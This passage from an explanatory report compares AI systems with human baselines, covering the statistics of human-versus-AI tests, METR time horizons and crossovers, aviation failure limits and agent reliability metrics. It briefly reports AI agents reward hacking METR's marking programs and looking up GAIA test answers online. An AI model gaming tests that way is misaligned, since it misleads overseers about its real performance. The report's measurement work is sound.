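Time and pay need more judgement. Assessors should get about as long as they have at work, because software may decide a claim in seconds and giving them the same time would be pointless. People also need a reason to try. The experts in McCaslin and colleagues' example entry had eight hours, earned $200 an hour, and received a bonus of up to $200 for a high score. Without enough time or motivation, people score below their real ability and the AI looks better than it should, which would overstate the risk in a test of dangerous capabilities.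 The insurer may have the opposite problem, because assessors who know that the software might replace them will probably take more care in the test than in their usual work. It would help to check their test scores against an audit of their past decisions.

Identical conditions aren't always fair. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites the researcher Chaz Firestone's distinction between performance and competence. Someone may have the ability to do a task but do badly because of how the testers present it. The *Best Practice* (2026) guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, accordingly lets testers adapt their prompts to a model when they want to find out the most it can do. The same reasoning would let people use a comfortable interface and take breaks. How far to adapt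 the conditions depends on the target. If the insurer wants to predict how the software will perform in its offices, it should test the version and settings it plans to install against assessors working as they normally do.

### Scoring both sides alike

The Network allows no such flexibility in marking. The same graders should apply the same criteria to every answer and, if possible, should not know which answers came from the AI system. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that AI graders recognise answers from models in their own family and mark them more generously, which would put people at a disadvantage. Checking a sample of the AI grades against those of human experts would reveal this bias.

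A change in the answer format can also distort the comparison. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a test in which models have to find the faults in virology lab procedures. OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% when they had to pick one correct answer from a list, but o3 scored 44% and o1 35% when they had to identify all the correct answers. The available human scores came from the harder version, so comparing them with a model's score on the easier one makes the model look better than it is. Kang and colleagues found that people's accuracy also fell, by 16 to 21 points, when they had to choose from the original lists of up to five options instead of from two.

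The target should also specify whether "human performance" means the average accuracy of individual assessors or the accuracy of their joint decision. If each assessor is right 82% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three will be right about 91% of the time. Software that is right 88% of the time would beat the average assessor but lose to the panel. Real assessors tend to get the same claims wrong, so the panel's advantage would be smaller than this, but it could still be large enough to change whether the software meets the target.

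### Testing a superhuman claim

Suppose the insurer now tests its software on 200 difficult claims and has a senior assessor decide each one as well. The software gets 88% right and the assessors 82%, so the insurer wants to announce that its software is superhuman.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the items in a test as a random draw from a much larger set of similar items. Another draw would have produced different scores, and the standard error measures the typical size of that variation. When each of n items is either right or wrong and the score is s, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n). That comes to 2.3 points for the software and 2.7 for the assessors. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(2.3² + 2.7²), or about 3.6 points. The 95% confidence interval is the observed difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about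 −1 to +13 points.

The interval includes zero, so the insurer has not established its claim. Six points is still the best estimate, and the software may well be better. The same result could satisfy a human-level target if the insurer had decided in advance to accept software up to two points worse than its assessors, because the interval rules out anything worse than that. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test.

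The interval applies to future claims of the same kind. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of the agency's statistical guidance, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar ones. The software scored higher on these 200 claims, but the insurer wants to know whether it would do so on the next 20,000. Because the insurer chose difficult claims, it also can't tell from this result how the software and the people compare on routine ones.

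**Pairing the claims.** Both sides decided the same 200 claims, and treating their scores as independent throws that information away. If the draw happened to include unusually hard claims, it probably lowered both scores and left the difference between them much as it was. Miller's formula for the standard error of a paired difference is

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

where SE_A and SE_B are the two standard errors and r is the correlation between the two sides' results, item by item. If r is 0.5, the standard error falls to 2.5 points and the interval narrows to between +1 and +11, which would establish the claim. A correlation of that size could arise if both sides were right on 157 claims and wrong on 17, the software alone was right on 19, and the assessors alone were right on 7.

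The insurer must calculate the correlation, r, from its own results, because pairing helps only if the same claims are hard for both people and software. In this example, r must be above about 0.26 for the interval to exclude zero. Two AI models may well be that strongly correlated, but people and AI may not be. Kang and colleagues compared an image model called SigLIP with the group of people whose mistakes most resembled its own. The two disagreed on about 370 of the 960 items, compared with about 430 expected by chance. With so little overlap, r would be around 0.13, and the insurer's interval would still include zero, running from −0.5 to +12.5. NIST found a similar mismatch on a set of graduate-level science questions, where the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for 22 language models.

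**Adding experts.** So far the calculation has allowed for luck in the choice of claims but not in the choice of assessors. If the insurer wants to draw conclusions about all its senior assessors, it has to allow for both. Suppose five assessors took 40 claims each, and that the true ability of such assessors varies with a standard deviation of five points. An unusually good assessor then raises the score on 40 claims at once. The variance of the human score grows from s(1 − s)/n to

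(s(1 − s) + (m − 1)t²)/n

where m is the number of claims per assessor and t is the standard deviation of their ability. The paired interval, which had excluded zero, widens to between about −1 and +13. If 25 assessors take eight claims each, it shrinks back to between +1 and +11. The insurer would get this improvement without paying for a single extra decision, just by spreading the same work over more people.

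*Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study with 17 radiologists and 500 cases, cites advice to use at least four readers, preferably more, if the results are meant to apply to other readers and cases. Having several assessors decide every claim also helps, because the human score then depends less on who got which file. But extra assessors can't make up for a small or unrepresentative sample of claims. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage of six points, the insurer would need about 550 claims with independent samples, or about 280 with paired claims and a correlation of 0.5. Neither figure accounts for differences between assessors.

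Published error margins may be too small even for the software. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small. If the true standard error for the insurer's software were 3.8 points instead of 2.3, the original interval would run from −3 to +15.

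### Reporting the comparison

Readers can check this only if the testers report it. STREAM, a reporting standard from McCaslin and colleagues, gives partial credit for reporting a minimum of information and full credit for reporting more. Its rules for human baselines would suit most other fields.

| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| People | How many, and their qualifications | How the testers recruited them, and any likely bias |
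| Results | Summary statistics for human performance | Uncertainty, the reason for choosing those statistics, and any important differences from the AI's test |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How the testers motivated people, and how long a typical question took |
| No human baseline | The reason, and another way to interpret the AI's score | Evidence for the reason, and a justification of the alternative |

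Reed and colleagues used the standard to assess three reports that AI companies published in spring 2025. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other sources, the model scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest, although one of these comparisons involved the mismatched virology test. The reports by OpenAI and Anthropic included human scores for that test but not the confidence intervals that Google DeepMind had supplied.

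STREAM assesses how well a report describes a test, so a report can earn full credit for accurately describing a poor baseline. Good advice has also not been enough to change practice. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) described common pitfalls in comparing people with machines and proposed principles for avoiding them, but four years later Kang and colleagues still found many benchmarks without a usable human score.

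A comparison should describe the AI as fully as the people. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited academic papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. Only 18.4% of the papers they could read in full gave the date of testing, and about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. The insurer should record its software version, settings and test date, and repeat the comparison when the supplier changes the model.

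## Comparing AI with human reliability on long tasks

One accuracy figure is enough for the insurer's routine claims, because each takes an assessor about the same effort. Fraud investigations vary much more, since checking an invoice may take fifteen minutes and investigating a staged accident may take days. People and AI systems both fail more often on longer tasks, but their success rates may fall at different speeds, so an AI can be more reliable than people on short tasks and less reliable on long ones.

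The best-known measure of how AI success changes with task length is the time horizon, from the research non-profit METR. A model's time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed with a given probability. Task length is measured by how long human experts take. This puts AI systems on a human-calibrated scale, but it doesn't show whether they are as reliable as people, because people don't always succeed at these tasks either.

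### How METR works out a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current method. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Many come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks). "Human-calibrated" is used in the scale sense here and doesn't specify how dependable an AI has to be.

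To measure how long tasks take people, METR hires professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to finish as quickly as possible. A typical task gets about four human attempts (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). METR excludes failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the n-th root of the product of n times. If one person succeeds in an hour and another in four hours, the task counts as two hours long, compared with two and a half using the ordinary average. The geometric mean suits a scale on which every doubling counts equally, and one very slow person affects it less. METR used an expert's estimate for the 29% of its 228 tasks that had no valid human timing, often because too few people had succeeded.

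The AI then attempts each task, normally six times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the marking program without properly doing the task.

METR next fits a curve to each model's results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the human time in minutes. The left-hand side, the logit of p, is the logarithm of the odds of success. The constant a is the logit for a one-minute task, and b is how much the logit falls each time the task doubles in length. The logit is zero when success and failure are equally likely, so the 50% horizon is 2^(a/b). At 80% the odds are four to one, so the horizon is 2^((a − ln 4)/b).

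Suppose the insurer tries out an AI agent for fraud investigations and finds that a = 6 and b = 0.85. The agent's 50% horizon is about 133 minutes and its 80% horizon about 43 minutes. By the same formula, its 99% horizon would be only about three minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could badly distort the result.

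A two-hour horizon refers to how long the task takes a person, not how long the AI works. On tasks it completes, the AI is usually several times faster than a person. A thousand one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task, since many people could share them out. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and an employee who knew the project well might need much less. The chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean an even chance on each one. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third and never solved another third.

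### The latest horizons

In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Most of the new figures lay within the old confidence intervals (METR, 2026). Since then, it has been difficult to find tasks long enough for the newest models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She explains that the suite has few very long tasks and that the human times for those are more often guesses. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

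METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) summarises it, partly from a report by the news site The Information. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that leading models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

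| Model | Time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | Nguyen and Fithian |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours | Cotra |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours (5.3 to 66) | Cotra |
| GPT-6 Astra | About a working week (success rate not given) | Faisal |

The last row fits the rest reasonably well. Doubling every 3.6 months from 12 hours in February gives about 46 hours by September, when GPT-6 Astra came out. The figure in that row is also near the top of what Cotra expected in January, when the median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with only about a one in five chance of more than 40.

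The human data behind the newest figure are weak, however. Faisal notes that most of the human times in the new task set are estimates. With only an estimate for a week-long task, METR may know roughly how long an expert would need, but not how often experts would succeed.

### Fixed success rates and human success rates

That missing success rate matters to anyone with a human-calibrated target in the reliability sense, because a 50% horizon compares an AI with a fixed pass mark that isn't based on how often people succeed. The insurer could instead record how often its own investigators succeed at each length of task and fit the same kind of curve to their results. It could then find the human-reliability crossover, the point where the human and AI curves meet.

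Suppose the investigators' curve has a = 3 and b = 0.48. Their 50% horizon is then 2^(3/0.48), or about 76 minutes, so the agent's 133 minutes looks comfortably superhuman. At the crossover the two logits are equal:

a_AI − b_AI × log₂(t) = a_H − b_H × log₂(t)

Solving for t gives

t = 2^((a_AI − a_H)/(b_AI − b_H))

With these values, t = 2^(3/0.37), which is about 276 minutes, or 4.6 hours.

| Length of task | AI agent succeeds | Investigators succeed |
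|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% | 75% |
| 1 hour | 73% | 54% |
| 4.6 hours | 29% | 29% |
| 16 hours | 8% | 15% |
| 40 hours | 3% | 8% |

The agent has the higher value of a, so it is well ahead on short investigations, but it also has the higher b, so each doubling in length hurts its performance more. On 16-hour investigations, people succeed almost twice as often as the agent. An insurer that looked only at the 50% horizons would have missed this, because both horizons are shorter than the length at which people overtake the agent.

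At the crossover of 4.6 hours, the agent and the investigators each fail 71% of the time, so the crossover doesn't mean that the agent can be trusted with investigations of that length. The measure shows who is more likely to succeed, which helps with dividing up the work, but not whether either is good enough. It also counts every failure equally, however harmful, so matching people's success rate meets only part of a human-calibrated reliability target.

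The formula needs care when the curves have similar slopes. If b is the same for both, the curves never meet, and the side with the higher a is better at every length. If the AI has the higher a and the lower b, the formula gives a length of less than a minute, and the AI is better at all longer tasks.

### Applying the crossover to METR's results

A reanalysis of METR's data, posted on the online forum LessWrong, proposed the crossover as a better guide to human-level performance than a fixed success rate. METR had recorded how often its hired experts succeeded as well as how long they took. The experts' curve had a = 2.55 and b = 0.39, which gave them a 50% horizon of 98 minutes. GPT-5's curve had a = 4.1 and b = 0.58, which gave it a 50% horizon of 2.3 hours. GPT-5 was more reliable than the experts on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours, nearly twice its 50% horizon. At that crossover, both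 succeeded a little over a third of the time.

Fitted as an exponential, the crossover also grew much faster, doubling every 1.9 months, compared with about every seven months for the 50% horizon over the same period. It grew faster because it becomes infinite as soon as the AI's b falls to the human value, which is well above zero. The 50% horizon, 2^(a/b), becomes infinite only if b falls to zero, which would mean that the AI succeeded just as often on a year-long task as on a short one. The reanalysis therefore favoured a curve that reaches infinity at a particular date, and projected that AI would overtake METR's experts at every task length around the middle of 2026. According to the reanalysis, the statistical support for this shape was sensitive to which models were included.

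Comparing AI with people in this way corrects the mistake of treating an 80% success rate on month-long tasks as human level without evidence that people reach it. If the experts' curve continued in a straight line to tasks of one working month, they would succeed less than 10% of the time. That extrapolation probably exaggerates how often professionals fail at month-long projects, since in ordinary jobs they get help, learn as they go and can often extend a deadline. The longest tasks in METR's set may also be harder than ordinary work of the same length, in the way that a difficult proof is harder than a long but routine report.

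When METR released its results for Claude Opus 4.5, the crossover jumped to 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years, from 440 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model. Claude's 50% horizon was only 4 hours 49 minutes. The crossover was so long because Claude's b was 0.40 and the experts' was 0.38, and the formula divided by the small difference between them. The author warned against taking the figure literally and read it as a sign that Claude had caught up with METR's human baseline over the whole range of tasks tested. That is a fair reading of the fitted curves. There are no tasks 444 billion minutes long, and both curves predict almost certain failure at that length.

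### How good the human baseline is

Whether Claude had caught up with skilled engineers in general, and not just with METR's sample, depends on how hard the people in that sample were trying. METR has played down its human success rates because it doesn't think the experts had strong enough incentives to succeed. They were supposed to work fast, and someone paid to be quick may abandon a task that an employee responsible for the result would finish.

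The reanalysis tested how much people's motivation could affect the crossover. On METR's curve, people succeed at about 22% of 16-hour tasks. If better-motivated people succeeded at 50%, with their performance on one-minute tasks unchanged, Claude's crossover would fall from 444 billion minutes to 35.9 minutes. The same change would put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 39.4 minutes, reversing the order of the two models. In the insurer's example, an equivalent change, from 15% to 50% at 16 hours, would cut the crossover from 4.6 hours to about 45 minutes.

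Much smaller errors also have large effects. If the investigators' b were 0.43 instead of 0.48, their success rate on one-hour tasks would be 61% instead of 54%, and the crossover would fall to 2.4 hours. If b were 0.53, the one-hour rate would be 47% and the crossover 11 hours. Measuring a success rate near 54% to within seven points takes about 200 attempts. METR typically has four per task, although fitting one curve to all the tasks pools their information. An insurer could reasonably use a crossover to decide which investigations to try first with the agent. But writing "a crossover of at least five hours" into a contract would be unwise without a large human baseline in which investigators had their normal pay and responsibilities.

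METR estimates task lengths by averaging only the successful human times, which leaves out everyone who worked for hours without finishing. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimates that including these failed attempts raises the estimated task lengths and increases the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. Uncertainty about the human times also widens the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. If METR's times were systematically wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a five-hour horizon could be anywhere from about two hours to eleven and a half.

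The doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are too short by the same factor, every model's horizon is too short by that factor, and the growth rate stays the same. If horizons double every 3.6 months, an error by a factor of 2.3 equals only a little over four months of progress. A forecaster can therefore tolerate errors that would be unacceptable to an employer who wants to know whether an agent can do a day's work.

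ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. Their faster times would make the long tasks look shorter than they are, relative to the easy ones, so recent progress would look slower than it was. Outsiders could check this only if METR released more data.

### Whether human time measures difficulty for AI

Even if human task times were measured perfectly, METR's formula would have a problem, because it assumes that every doubling in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the formula's straight line with a flexible curve that could rise at different speeds, then compared how well the two versions predicted results on groups of related tasks not used to fit them.

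The curve was close to straight over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Within that range, a task that takes people ten times as long is barely harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. For models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, the correction sometimes moved the estimate outside METR's original 95% confidence interval. Nguyen and Fithian object to treating equal steps on the chart as equal progress. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and their estimates of the models' underlying ability, once rescaled, almost coincide with METR's horizons.

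METR originally gave each model its own slope, b. When Nguyen and Fithian gave all the models the same b, predictions improved on 11 of their 12 measures, which suggests that much of the difference in slope between models is noise. That difference produced Claude Opus 4.5's crossover of 845,000 years. If Claude had kept its 50% horizon but had GPT-5's b of 0.58, its crossover would have been between 30 and 50 hours, depending on how one rounds the human slope. That would still be far ahead of GPT-5's. Reports of a crossover should therefore include calculations with both a shared slope and separate ones.

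The shape of the curve beyond METR's longest tasks is unknown. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why new, longer tasks should continue the straight line, and they think flat or unusually steep stretches could appear. In other fields, human time may not predict AI success well enough to be useful. They cite METR's own finding that human time was a poor guide to AI success at understanding videos, and a similar finding by Mertens and colleagues across a broad range of economically valuable tasks. The insurer can check this fairly easily by plotting the agent's success against the time its investigators took on closed cases. If long cases are no harder for the agent than short ones, the insurer should sort them by something else, such as the number of documents or witnesses.

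*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a well-known set of mathematical programming problems and compared it with a curve on which success decays exponentially with human time, so that every extra minute of human work carries the same risk of failure. The two methods ranked the models in much the same order and gave similar horizons. The paper recommends treating a horizon as a summary of one test, since it depends on the human baseline, the type of task and the mix of attempts available for each model.

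### From test tasks to real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can score, while most jobs are messier. METR found that AI agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their performance fell substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of using an automatic test. METR expects horizons for different kinds of economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

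*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's results with figures OpenAI and Google published on their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal puts the internal horizons at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes for Google. Naam argues that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in practice and that the gap is growing.

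The gap is too large for a METR horizon to be treated as the length of job an AI can take over in an office. The gap is weaker evidence about how AI compares with people, because Naam's comparison uses a fixed 80% mark and staff may give AI vague or even impossible requests that their colleagues would also fail to complete. To find the crossover for this work, the companies would need to know how often their own employees succeed at the same requests within the same limits.

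In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the research organisation Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work and judged the results by what it would expect of an employee. None of the six met that standard, including the two that rank highest on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities. An employee standard describes work that the employer would accept, which people may not produce every time. Before the insurer holds its agent to such a standard, it should mark a sample of its investigators' reports in the same way, without telling the markers who wrote them.

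## Setting reliability targets without a human reference

With an absolute target, the insurer does not have to measure its own staff's performance. It can require the software to make no more than one severe error per 10,000 claims, however many its assessors make. The insurer still has to choose a sensible number and find a way to show that the software meets it. Engineers who build aircraft and industrial safety equipment have worked on both problems for decades.

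### Failure rates in aviation and industry

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets stricter limits for failures that do more harm. The table shows the limits in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which apply to the average probability of a given failure per hour of flight.

| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
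| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The one-in-a-billion limit applies separately to each possible catastrophic failure of an aircraft's systems, not to the overall accident rate. It goes back to British regulators' work on Concorde in the 1960s. The regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that system faults caused a tenth of them, so they wanted Concorde to have fewer than one severe accident from system faults per 10 million hours. They later assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave each a limit of one per billion hours. The limit therefore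 began as a comparison with the accident record of the time, and it is absolute only in that regulators have kept it fixed since.

The insurer could set its own limit in the same way. If it handles a million claims a year and decides it can tolerate 100 severe errors, the limit is one per 10,000 claims. If it can think of ten kinds of severe error, such as refusing a valid fire claim or paying the wrong person, the limit for each kind is one per 100,000 claims.

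IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is a comparable standard for industrial safety equipment. Its measure is safety integrity, where high integrity means a low rate of dangerous failures or a low probability that a safety function fails when needed (IEC, 2022). According to Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels*, a device at level 4, the top level, may fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands if it works only on demand, as an emergency shut-off valve does. A level 4 device that works continuously may have between one dangerous failure per 100 million hours and one per billion. The insurer's limit of one in 10,000 is numerically at the lenient end of level 4.

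Testing alone can't establish rates this low. If software makes no severe errors on n claims, the insurer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the insurer would need about 30,000 claims without a severe error. Showing that a failure rate is below one in a billion flight hours would take about three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flying. Aircraft makers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of individual parts, and they design the aircraft so that no single failure causes a catastrophe. If a system is too complex to test exhaustively, the FAA lets aircraft makers rely partly on strict control of how they develop it. The FAA doesn't accept a calculated rate below the limit if experience shows that the failure can happen.

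Most of this is hard to apply to AI agents. In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that none of these terms is yet well defined for an agent. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, people may ask it to do almost anything, and the software and data around it keep changing. The insurer's routine claims are an easier case, because the insurer can define a severe error and sample typical claims. An agent that investigates fraud by searching the web and emailing witnesses is much harder to describe with a single failure rate.

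### Twelve measures of an agent's reliability

Rabanser and colleagues therefore started with what they could measure. They took four dimensions of reliability from safety engineering and divided them into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1. The table shows the range of scores on each dimension, taken from the researchers' online dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

| Dimension | Metrics | Lowest and highest of 15 agents |
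|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome on repeated runs; same types of action; same order of actions; similar cost | 0.69 to 0.84 |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept when tools fail, when data formats change, and when users reword instructions | 0.84 to 0.99 |
| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination; a Brier score that reflects both | 0.43 to 0.84 |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule; how much harm the violations could do | 0.77 to 1.00 |

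Each robustness score is the agent's accuracy under the disruption divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. If rewording the instructions cuts accuracy from 80% to 72%, the score is 0.9. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. A severe violation counts as 1, a medium one as 0.5 and a mild one as 0.25, and only the worst violation in each task counts.

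The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average can hide rare disasters. For example, the insurer's AI makes five severe errors per 1,000 claims and has a safety score of 0.995, while its assessors make one and score 0.999. If safety were a quarter of the overall score, the AI's higher rate of severe errors would lower that score by only 0.001. The target for severe errors should therefore be a separate limit.

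*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds two more dimensions, recoverability and governability, for systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory.

### Two agents that are right 80% of the time

Consistency of outcome is the metric that differs most clearly from accuracy. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, the variance of the result is p(1 − p), which is greatest at 0.25, when success and failure are equally likely. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from one gives

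1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

An agent's score is the mean of this value over all tasks.

Suppose the insurer tries two agents, each of which decides 80% of claims correctly. The erratic agent has an 80% chance of being right on each claim, so it scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. The steady agent is always right on 80% of claims and always wrong on the other 20%. It scores (2 × 1 − 1)² = 1 on the first group and (2 × 0 − 1)² = 1 on the second, so its overall score is 1.

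A supervisor may well prefer the steady agent. For example, if it always fails on subsidence claims, the insurer can send those to its assessors. If the assessors get their usual 92% right, the combined accuracy is 98.4%. Sending a fifth of the erratic agent's claims to assessors raises accuracy only to 82.4%, because the insurer can't tell which claims the agent will get wrong.

This advantage depends on whether the supervisor can recognise the troublesome claims in advance. If those claims look like all the others, a perfect consistency score is little help, and the same customers will be treated wrongly every time they apply. Repeating the steady agent's work doesn't change its decisions, but if the erratic agent's errors are independent from run to run, the insurer can run it five times on each claim and take the majority decision, which will be right 94% of the time.

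An agent can also be consistent without being competent, since one that fails every task every time scores 1 for consistency. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, one of the two tests in the study, the least accurate agent got 12.9% of tasks right and the most accurate got 79.2%, yet both scored 0.84 for consistency of outcome. A consistency target therefore needs an accuracy target as well.

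The target also needs a fixed number of runs. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, and with so few runs an erratic agent will sometimes look steady by luck. Over five runs, the insurer's erratic agent would score about 0.49 on average instead of 0.36. The formula matters too, because a contract requiring a score of 0.6 would have been much harder to meet under the version in the researchers' February 2026 preprint than under the current one. The earlier version gave zero to any task on which the five runs did not all agree, and the researchers corrected it after four readers pointed out the mistake.

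### Small gains in reliability

The final study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They range from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. One of the two tests, GAIA, has 165 tasks that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. The other, τ-bench, simulates airline customers who want refunds or changes to their bookings. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. They gave the agents five rewordings of each task, changed the format of the data, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

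Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily, while reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. *What makes AI Agents Reliable?*, by the software company causaLens, reports the preprint's trend on GAIA as a rise of about 0.21 a year in accuracy and 0.03 in reliability. Those figures predate the correction to the consistency formula, but the dashboard shows a similar pattern across agents. On GAIA, an agent with 25.7% accuracy has a reliability score of 0.82, and one with 79.2% accuracy scores 0.84.

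The two scales are not directly comparable, so a sevenfold difference between the slopes may exaggerate the gap. If we instead compare how far each measure falls short of a perfect score, reliability still lags accuracy, but by less. Across both tests, the least accurate agent fails 83% of the time and the most accurate fails 20%, a fourfold reduction. Their reliability scores are 0.69 and 0.85, so the shortfall halves, from 0.31 to 0.15.

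But about four-fifths of that improvement comes from predictability, and some of it may just reflect better accuracy. The dashboard's predictability score is its Brier score, one minus the average squared gap between an agent's confidence and the result. An agent that was always certain would have a score equal to its accuracy, so its predictability would rise from 0.17 to 0.80 as its accuracy rose from 17% to 80%, even if it had learned nothing about when it was likely to fail. Consistency and robustness each differ by only 0.05 between the same two agents. The claim that reliability has improved little is therefore strongest for consistency, which also has plenty of room to improve.

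Agents choose similar types of action from run to run but put them in different orders. Most handle tool failures well, but some do much worse when a user rewords the request. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. The newest models break far fewer rules, and their most common violation is charging or refunding the wrong amount.

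The four newer models that Rabanser and colleagues added to the final version were all noticeably more accurate than earlier ones. On GAIA, however, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The researchers also found that agents had often looked up GAIA's answers on websites that host copies of the test, and they blocked the common sites.

*Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, a study of 18 models by the data company Toloka, provides a separate check. The best model on routine office tasks, GPT-5.5, solved 52% of them in all five runs and about 60% under the most generous scoring. That gap is much smaller than the one for the insurer's erratic agent, which would get 80% of claims right on average but only 33% right five times out of five. This suggests that GPT-5.5 mostly failed the same tasks each time, which makes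 it more like the steady agent.

These results are still a narrow basis for general claims, because Rabanser and colleagues used only two tests, one software set-up for each, and an AI model to judge safety. Models released since mid-2026 may also be more reliable. But the results do show that a developer cannot assume reliability will follow from accuracy, so anyone who needs reliability should set a target for it.

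### Absolute limits or human ones

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before they let an agent work on its own, and require more of agents that act without human review. They don't say what the scores should be. In *New Paper*, a blog post on the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that an agent acting alone in a high-stakes job would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before the nature of its failures stopped mattering. They also expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability (the gap between an agent's reliability score and a perfect 1) to be about as hard as the last.

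One reason to prefer an absolute limit is that copies of an AI system share their faults. Suppose the insurer has three copies of its software vote on every claim, and each copy makes five severe errors per 1,000 claims. If those errors were independent, two or more copies would make a severe error on the same claim less than once in 10,000 claims, and the insurer would meet its target. But if just a tenth of the errors came from a flaw that all three shared, the rate would be between five and six per 10,000. If all of them did, voting would not lower the error rate. The FAA warns that such calculations for aircraft equipment often assume independence that may not exist, and it expects manufacturers to look for common causes such as design and maintenance errors. The problem is worse for copies of one AI model, because they are the same program.

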